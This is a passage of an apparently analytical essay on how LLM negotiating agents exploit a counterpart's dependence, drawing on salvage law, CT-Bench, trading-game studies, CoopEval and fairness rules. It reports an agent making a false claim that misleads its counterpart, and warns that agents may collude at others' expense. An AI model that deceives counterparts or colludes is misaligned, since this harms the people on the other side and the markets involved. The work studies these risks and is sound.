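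The court accepted that the tug deserved payment, but it did not let the ship's desperation determine the amount. The 1989 International Convention on Salvage similarly lets courts change a contract made under the influence of danger if its terms are unfair. Courts set rewards to encourage salvage, considering the value saved, the danger and the salvors' skill, so a salvor can earn more than its costs. This resembles offering P-Red 5 points for its chip and a further reward for helping, although salvage law gives no formula for deciding whether 13 extra points is too much.

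The convention treats human life differently. A ship's master must help anyone in danger of being lost at sea if he or she can do so without seriously endangering the ship and the people on board, and the people saved owe no payment. The nonworseness claim depends on a right to refuse help, which the master has for cargo but not for people.

Outside shipping, English judges have been more cautious. In *Lloyds Bank v Bundy* (1975), an elderly farmer had mortgaged his home to secure his son's business debts. The Court of Appeal released him from the mortgage, and Lord Denning proposed a general doctrine of "inequality of bargaining power". The doctrine would protect someone who agreed to very unfair terms without independent advice, when their own needs, ignorance or infirmity had badly weakened their position and the other side had applied undue pressure. The other two judges relied on the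 narrower ground of undue influence. In a 1985 case, Lord Scarman questioned whether the law needed such a general principle.

Even Denning's version would not have condemned every deal between a strong party and a weak one. P-Blue had a serious need, but the terms left it with most of the surplus, and it is unclear whether P-Red's refusal to help for less would count as undue pressure. American courts tend to refuse to enforce a contract as unconscionable only if the weaker party lacked a meaningful choice and the terms unreasonably favour the other side.

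Advice helps with only some kinds of weakness. The legal scholar Hugh Beale pointed out in 1986 that the master of a ship drifting onto rocks would be open to exploitation even with the entire House of Lords aboard to advise him. The two GPT-4.1 negotiations differ in this way. On board 24, P-Red accepted a false claim that it could have checked, so a better adviser would have helped. On board 53, P-Blue already understood its position. A more capable model might have bargained the price down a little, but it would still have needed the chip.

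### What an agent owes to each side

When an agent negotiates for a person, any harsh terms it wins benefit that person, its principal, and hurt the other side. Wyse and colleagues argue that agents should pursue their principals' goals "selfishly" unless told otherwise, and cooperate only when both sides benefit. They reason that a person who gives an agent their banking details doesn't want it to donate their money to charity, or to accept a bad deal because the other side asked politely.

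An agent has good reason to bargain hard within the rules. If it gives up 8 points out of kindness, it is giving away its principal's points, not its own. It also seldom knows enough to judge who deserves kindness, because the other side may be richer than the principal or may have invented its hardship. If agents became lenient whenever a counterpart claimed to be desperate, negotiators would learn to make that claim. If the counterpart also has a loyal agent, each side has someone looking after its interests, as the clients of opposing lawyers do.

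Loyalty has limits, however, because a principal can't give an agent permission to do what the principal has no right to do. If it would be wrong for me to ask a person trapped in a pit for a million euros in return for a rope, it would also be wrong for me to send an agent to ask. Many principals wouldn't want such a deal anyway. Someone who tells an agent to get a good price for a used generator may be ashamed to learn that it charged a flooded neighbour ten times the normal amount. An agent told only to maximize the price can't infer that its principal approves of every way of doing so.

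Delegation also makes it harder to say who is responsible. Benjamin Ferguson argues that A exploits B only if A gains unfairly and believes, or ought to believe, that these gains wrong B. When an agent does the bargaining, there may be no one who meets both conditions. The principal gets the money but may never read the transcript, and the agent has the relevant information but doesn't gain. To blame the principal, we have to show that they ought to have known how the agent would bargain. That is easier when they told it to be selfish, as in the CT-Bench prompts, than when they only asked for a good deal.

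The number of negotiations matters too. A landlord who presses one desperate tenant affects one household. But if thousands of landlords use the same model and it always raises the rent when an applicant reveals an urgent need, applicants can't avoid the increase by going to another landlord. The market price in Wertheimer's test would then offer them little protection, because it would already include the surcharge.

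These arguments support a limited duty to the counterpart rather than equal concern for both sides. An agent can cite its principal's real alternatives, refuse a loss and ask for a share of the gain. It has much less reason to raise a price solely because the other person faces an emergency or because the agent itself made them dependent. Reasonable people will disagree about the terms in cases between these, and an agent that quietly applied its own theory of fairness would be making a choice that belongs to its principal. It could instead tell the principal that a harsher deal is available, explain what the other person would lose, and ask whether to pursue it.

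## Ways to limit the exploitation of dependence

An agent that asks its principal before pressing an advantage protects the other side only if the principal will give up the extra gain. A dependent party is safer with a remedy that also works against a selfish counterpart. Wyse and colleagues tested two possible remedies, changing the form of the contract and hiding the players' positions from each other. The evidence on refusal rules, mediators and extra partners comes from other games or from arithmetic.

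### The form of the contract

On asymmetric boards, tile contracts raised the dependent player's average score by 68% without significantly changing the independent player's. Tile contracts also had more even terms. Of these contracts, 49% were symmetric, whereas points contracts gave points to only one player on 39% of these boards.

One reason may be that points are easier to ask for than tiles. P-Red can raise its demand from 10 points to 18 in one sentence, and the extra points benefit it on any route. A tile contract offers P-Red little on a route of its own colour, where the green goal is the only square that P-Blue can cover. To gain more, P-Red has to switch to a route with blue squares and get P-Blue to cover them. Wyse and colleagues suggest that models may miss such opportunities and default to balanced terms. The prompt probably contributed, since it gave P-Red a best route that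 P-Red could already cover.

If this explanation is right, the protection is temporary, because tile contracts allow harsher terms than points contracts do. Suppose P-Blue's best route has four blue squares, one red square and the green goal. P-Red could walk the same route and ask P-Blue to cover the blue squares and the goal for both players, offering only one red chip in return. P-Red would spend two chips, one for each player's step onto the red square, and score 90. P-Blue would spend ten chips and score 50. The harshest points contract would leave P-Red with 85 and P-Blue with 55. A selfish P-Blue that expects to score zero without a deal should accept either contract.

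If P-Red planned better, it could also start rejecting balanced contracts, because an even swap of tiles leaves it with at most 70 points, which it can score on its own. P-Blue might then face harsher terms or get no contract at all.

The overall results show what each type of contract achieved in the version of the game where players could otherwise only promise to pay for each other's steps:

| Contract | Average Gini | Both players finished | Both beat their solo scores (asymmetric boards) | Contracts accepted |
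|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 60% | 0% | – |
| Points | 0.17 | 62% | 10% | 92% |
| Tile | 0.12 | 79% | 6% | 80% |
| Natural language | 0.21 | 57% | 9% | 87% |

The Gini coefficients are a poor measure of how harsh the terms were, because the coefficient is 0.5 whenever only one player finishes, whatever the contract. If every unfinished game had a coefficient of 0.5 and every finished game ended in equal scores, the averages would be about 0.20, 0.19, 0.11 and 0.22, close to the actual ones. Tile contracts therefore seem to have reduced inequality mainly by helping more players reach the goal.

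Contracts needed precise terms. In the natural-language version, the players also agreed on tiles, but the conversation served as the contract. On mutually dependent boards, both players finished in 46% of these games, compared with 79% under tile contracts and 61% with no contract. Both kinds of contract covered about 2.6 tiles per game, but the two players needed four chips from each other in total, so they had to arrange the rest through ordinary promises. They proposed fewer than half as many of these promises under natural-language contracts as under tile contracts. When models declined to trade, they cited the existing contract 94% of the time, compared with 74% under tile contracts. A vague agreement can leave a dependent player worse off than no agreement, because both sides treat the problem as solved.

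Models accepted tile contracts less often than points contracts, although some of the refusals came on boards where neither player needed help. When players could swap chips directly, both beat their solo scores on 26% of asymmetric boards with points contracts, 20% with no contract and 17% with tile contracts. A contract that makes it hard to compensate the stronger player can limit what that player gets for helping, but it can also remove their reason to help.

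### Hiding a party's need

P-Red gained less than half as many net points when the players could not see each other's state. A dependent party therefore has reason to hide its need, but secrecy can also prevent good deals. If P-Red doesn't know which squares P-Blue cannot pay for, it cannot offer to cover them.

Erdogan and colleagues measured both effects in a trading game. Two agents each held plenty of one resource but preferred the other agent's, and they could see each other's stocks. In one condition, each agent was told only its own valuations of the resources. In another, it was also told which resource the other agent preferred, and in a third it was told the other agent's exact valuations.

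In one market, two copies of Claude Sonnet 5 that knew only their own values swapped one unit for one and achieved half of the possible total gain. When they also knew which resource the other preferred, they swapped two units for two and achieved all of it. When they knew each other's exact values, one agent gave one unit and got two. That agent gained more than before, but the total gain fell to 75% of the maximum.

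Across 90 markets, the effect of telling agents each other's exact values, instead of just the preferred resource, depended on the model. When copies of GPT-6 Sol learned the exact values, their total gain fell from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum. Exact values also led them to make more counteroffers that raised the proposer's own gain but lowered the total. In markets where the second agent had more room to do this, the number of such counteroffers rose from 0.63 to 1.50 per negotiation. The second agent's gain rose by 11.1 percentage points of the maximum, and the first agent's fell by 22.5. With Sonnet 5, exact values raised the total from 72.1% to 85.6%, and both sides gained.

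For models like GPT-6 Sol, the results favour telling the other side what one wants but not how badly. P-Blue, for example, could name the red square it wants P-Red to cover without adding that it has no other route. This works less well when good trades are hard to find. With ten resources instead of two, having exact values raised the total gain for nine of the ten models. Conversation can make up for some of the missing information. When GPT-5.1 knew only its own values, extending the talks from two messages to twelve raised the total gain by 30.6 percentage points, compared with 2.8 points when it had exact values from the start.

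When the only issue was a price, full information helped some models agree but made the terms more lopsided. In four-message negotiations, copies of GPT-5.1 reached a deal 70% of the time when they knew only that some price would benefit both, and 93% when they knew each other's exact figures. Erdogan and colleagues scored the evenness of each deal as 4x(1 − x), where x is one side's share of the surplus, so an equal split scores 1. The average for signed deals fell from 0.84, the score of a 70–30 split, to 0.24, the score of a split of about 94–6.

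Allowing counteroffers reduced the advantage of going first. With full information and only two messages, which left no room for a counteroffer, GPT-5.1 sellers got 97.3% of the surplus when they went first and 0.4% when they went second. With six messages, they got 74.5% and 32.6%. Several other models also reached more even deals in longer talks, but Grok 4.7 sellers still took 98.7% when they opened. Allowing more messages is an easy safeguard to add, but how well it works apparently depends on how the second side uses them.

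### Checking claims about alternatives

If Mohan could check whether Aruna's rival buyer exists, she would gain nothing by inventing one. If 30% of sellers have an offer of £64,000 but all claim to, he gains £7,000 on average by insisting on £60,000. A free check would raise this to £8,800, because he could match the real offers and ignore the false claims.

The check saves sales that would otherwise fail, but it doesn't lower the price for a buyer who faces a real rival. It would not have helped P-Blue on board 53 either, because P-Red's claims about who needed whom were true. On board 24, a program that listed the possible routes would have exposed P-Blue's false claim immediately.

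Proof can even weaken a dependent party. When both players' states are hidden, P-Blue may hold out for better terms because it doubts that P-Red can finish alone. If P-Red could prove that it can, P-Blue would lose that reason. And once players who can finish alone can easily prove it, a player that offers no proof probably can't. A rule that lets parties verify their alternatives therefore helps those who face bluffs but exposes those who were relying on the other side's uncertainty. Proof of what is on the board also cannot show whether P-Red would really refuse 15 points.

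### Refusing terms that reward the other side

A dependent party can also adopt a policy that makes harsh demands unprofitable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and decision theory, proposed one in *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013). Under his rule, an agent accepts less than its fair share only if the other side also gets less than its fair share.

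Yudkowsky gives the example of a game in which two agents can each get 12 points by cooperating throughout, or 8 if cooperation fails. One demands a deal that gives it 14 and the other 9. The second agent would gain a point by accepting, but an agent known to accept such deals will keep being offered them. He therefore thinks it should refuse.

The rule still leaves room for compromise with someone who honestly disagrees about fairness. If you think 12 points each is fair, and the other agent thinks it should get 13 and you 11, you would reject that split under the rule, because it rewards the other agent for its view. But you could accept a less efficient deal that gives you 10 points and the other agent 11. You would both get less than 12, so the other agent gains nothing by having, or pretending to have, a different standard.

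This requires a deal that is worse for both sides, such as a smaller trade, and there may not be one. A commenter on the post suggested a version that needs only the ability to refuse. The agent accepts an unfair demand with a probability low enough that the other side gains less on average than it would from a fair demand. Suppose the surplus is 70 points and you consider 35 each fair. The other side demands 50, and both sides gain nothing if you refuse. If you accept with probability q, the other side gains 50q on average, which is less than 35 if q is below 0.7. At 0.69, the other side expects 34.5 points, slightly less than it would get by asking for 35. You expect only 13.8, because you get 20 points when you accept and nothing when you refuse.

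The policy loses nothing if it deters the demand, but it leads to large losses when the two sides sincerely believe in different splits. Suppose Ada believes she should get 50 of the 70 points and Ben 20, while Ben believes each should get 35, and both follow the probabilistic rule.

| What happens | Ada's average gain | Ben's average gain | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada proposes 50–20; Ben accepts with probability just under 0.7 | 35 | 14 | 21 |
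| Ben proposes 35–35; Ada accepts with probability just under 0.57 | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Each gets what the other considers that person's fair share | 35 | 20 | 15 |

In the first two rows, the two sides lose 30 to 43% of the surplus on average, even though neither is trying to exploit the other. The last row follows a proposal by another commenter, Stuart, which wastes less and gives neither side a reason to exaggerate its own fair share. But Ada's gain no longer depends on what she says Ben deserves, so she could reduce his share out of spite without losing anything herself. A critic in the discussion therefore preferred Yudkowsky's rule, whose small penalty for unfairness gives each side a reason to treat the other fairly.

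The rule also needs an outside standard of fairness, which Yudkowsky assumes exists. On board 53, P-Blue's response depends on that standard. If P-Blue considers equal gains fair, it should accept the transfer of 18 points, because P-Red gains only 13 and P-Blue gains 57. If it thinks a transfer of 10 points would be fair, P-Red's proper gain is 5, and P-Blue should accept the 18-point demand with a probability below 5/13, or about 0.38. P-Blue's own average gain then drops from 57 points to about 22, in order to deny P-Red an extra 8. Because the dependent party loses most when talks fail, it also loses most from a policy of refusing.

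The refusals serve a purpose only if the other side knows about the policy before making its demand. In Yudkowsky's example, the agents can read each other's source code. P-Blue had no comparable way to show P-Red how it would respond, and it would have lost points by refusing after the demand. A model that negotiates thousands of times is in a better position, because counterparts can learn how it reacts.

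Refusing unfair offers works poorly against a party with many other partners, which is also the party that can argue most strongly from its counterpart's dependence. Yudkowsky gives the example of a seller who responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half as many paperclips. This does not penalize a buyer who can get the same offer from another seller.

### Mediators and rules for choosing agents

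A mediator can use information that the parties would be unwise to give each other. Erdogan and colleagues tested this with four models in 30 of the two-resource markets. A third copy of the same model proposed a trade, which each agent then privately accepted or rejected. The mediator did best when it had both sides' exact values, and came close to the largest possible total gain. When the agents negotiated directly in the same markets, they did better knowing only each other's preferred resource than when they knew each other's exact values. But the mediator aimed to maximize total gains, while each negotiator pursued its own, so the improvement did not come only from keeping the values confidential.

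That goal would not protect P-Blue on board 53. Every transfer leaves the total at 140 points, so a mediator that maximizes only the total has no basis for choosing 5 points over 20. To limit exploitation, it would need a rule for dividing the gains.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediators with contracts and other mechanisms in four social dilemmas, games in which each player does better by defecting but everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect. In its Prisoner's Dilemma, two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing. A mediator can announce that it will choose for any player who delegates to it, cooperating if both delegate and defecting if only one does. Delegating then never scores lower than defecting, and both players get 2 points if both delegate.

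Six models, each told to maximize its own points, played in all combinations. Each player first proposed a mediator or a contract, and the players then voted on the proposals. The models' scores averaged 7% without either mechanism, 70% with mediators and 80% with contracts, where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% the payoff when everyone cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues then simulated a population in which better-performing models became more common. Scores rose to almost 100% with either mechanism and fell to 2% without one.

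The mechanisms thus worked among selfish players, but a high total payoff can still be divided unevenly. Contracts in these games let players pay each other depending on what they did. Under contracts, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, used without reasoning, averaged 114% of the cooperative payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". A payment that makes cooperation worthwhile can also be larger than needed, as can happen with a points contract in CT-Bench.

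Delegation and contracts were also voluntary, so they left each player's outside option intact. On an asymmetric board, P-Red would accept a mediator only if it expected more than 70 points. The mediator could still propose a transfer of 10, which would leave P-Red 5 points better off. But if P-Red can reject that and bargain with P-Blue directly, it may prefer to demand 18. To limit exploitation, the mediator would probably have to be the only way to reach a deal.

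Mediation can also begin before the agents meet. In the 2026 position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz argue that platforms should influence which agents people deploy. They treat that choice as a separate game, since the best agent for one side depends on the agent the other side picks.

In one invented example, two firms bargain over a contract, and the second can give its agent a tool for looking up market prices, which shifts bargaining power towards that firm. If both firms choose what is best for themselves, each ends up with 3.90. Banning the tool raises total welfare from 7.80 to 8.47 but makes the division unequal. The first firm gets 4.62 and the second gets 3.85, slightly less than without the ban.

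Madmon and Tennenholtz then used results from earlier bargaining games between 13 older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They calculated which models two self-interested users would choose and how a platform could change that choice. Restricting both users to a selection of Gemini models raised their combined payoff by about 11%. This worked only if the platform also excluded one weak Gemini model, since including it created a second possible outcome that was worse than no restriction. Recommending pairs of models, and giving users vouchers if both followed the advice, raised the combined payoff by about 30%, and the vouchers cost about 10% of the original payoff.

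The platform in these calculations maximized the combined payoff, but Madmon and Tennenholtz note that it could instead try to reduce the gap between the two users. They acknowledge that a user who loses an advantage may consider this unfair. Neither their paper nor *CoopEval* tested dependence arguments directly, so the results show that mediation can improve combined payoffs but don't show that it would have got P-Blue a better price.

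### More partners and different instructions

An additional partner reduces dependence itself. Suppose a second independent player on board 53 offers P-Blue a red chip for 8 points. P-Blue can now score 67 without the first P-Red, so it has no reason to accept a contract for 18 points that would leave it with 57. The first P-Red can no longer truthfully say, "You cannot reach your goal without me." If the two suppliers keep undercutting each other, the price falls towards 5 points, which is what a supplier loses by giving up the chip. This is what Emerson meant by finding another source, and it gets P-Blue a better deal without having to win an argument about fairness.

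The second supplier is a real alternative only if it has the right chips and enough time to deliver them. The suppliers must also compete. Tewolde and colleagues warn that agents may cooperate at the expense of others, as firms do when they collude. The contracts and mediators that help players out of a social dilemma could also help two P-Reds keep the price at 18. Wyse and colleagues ran CT-Bench with only two players, and say larger games would let researchers study collusion and coalitions, among other things.

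They also used only one set of instructions, which told every model to be selfish. A principal could tell its agent to be less selfish, but Tewolde and colleagues caution that relying on prompts or training requires well-meaning users or developers. Cooperative agents may also do badly among selfish ones. Without any mechanism, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four dilemmas. It earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected, and the simulated competition drove it out.

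Restraint carries less risk for a player in a strong position. A P-Red that asks for 10 points instead of 18 still does better than it could alone, provided that P-Blue reaches the goal and hands over the points. It is unclear whether principals would accept giving up the other 8 points.

Researchers could compare instructions by replaying the asymmetric boards with different prompts for P-Red. One could keep the selfish wording, one could ask for good terms without using the other side's need as a reason, and one could ask for a deal that clearly benefits both sides. Researchers would have to record the terms and final scores as well as the arguments, because a P-Red that stops mentioning P-Blue's need may still demand 18 points. In the supply-chain game, models could use a strong position through their offers alone.

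Instructions for P-Blue are also worth testing, and they don't depend on the stronger side's goodwill. Telling a model to keep its limit private and to check every claim of independence would take its principal almost no effort, and might have prevented P-Blue's quick concession on board 53 and P-Red's mistaken one on board 24.
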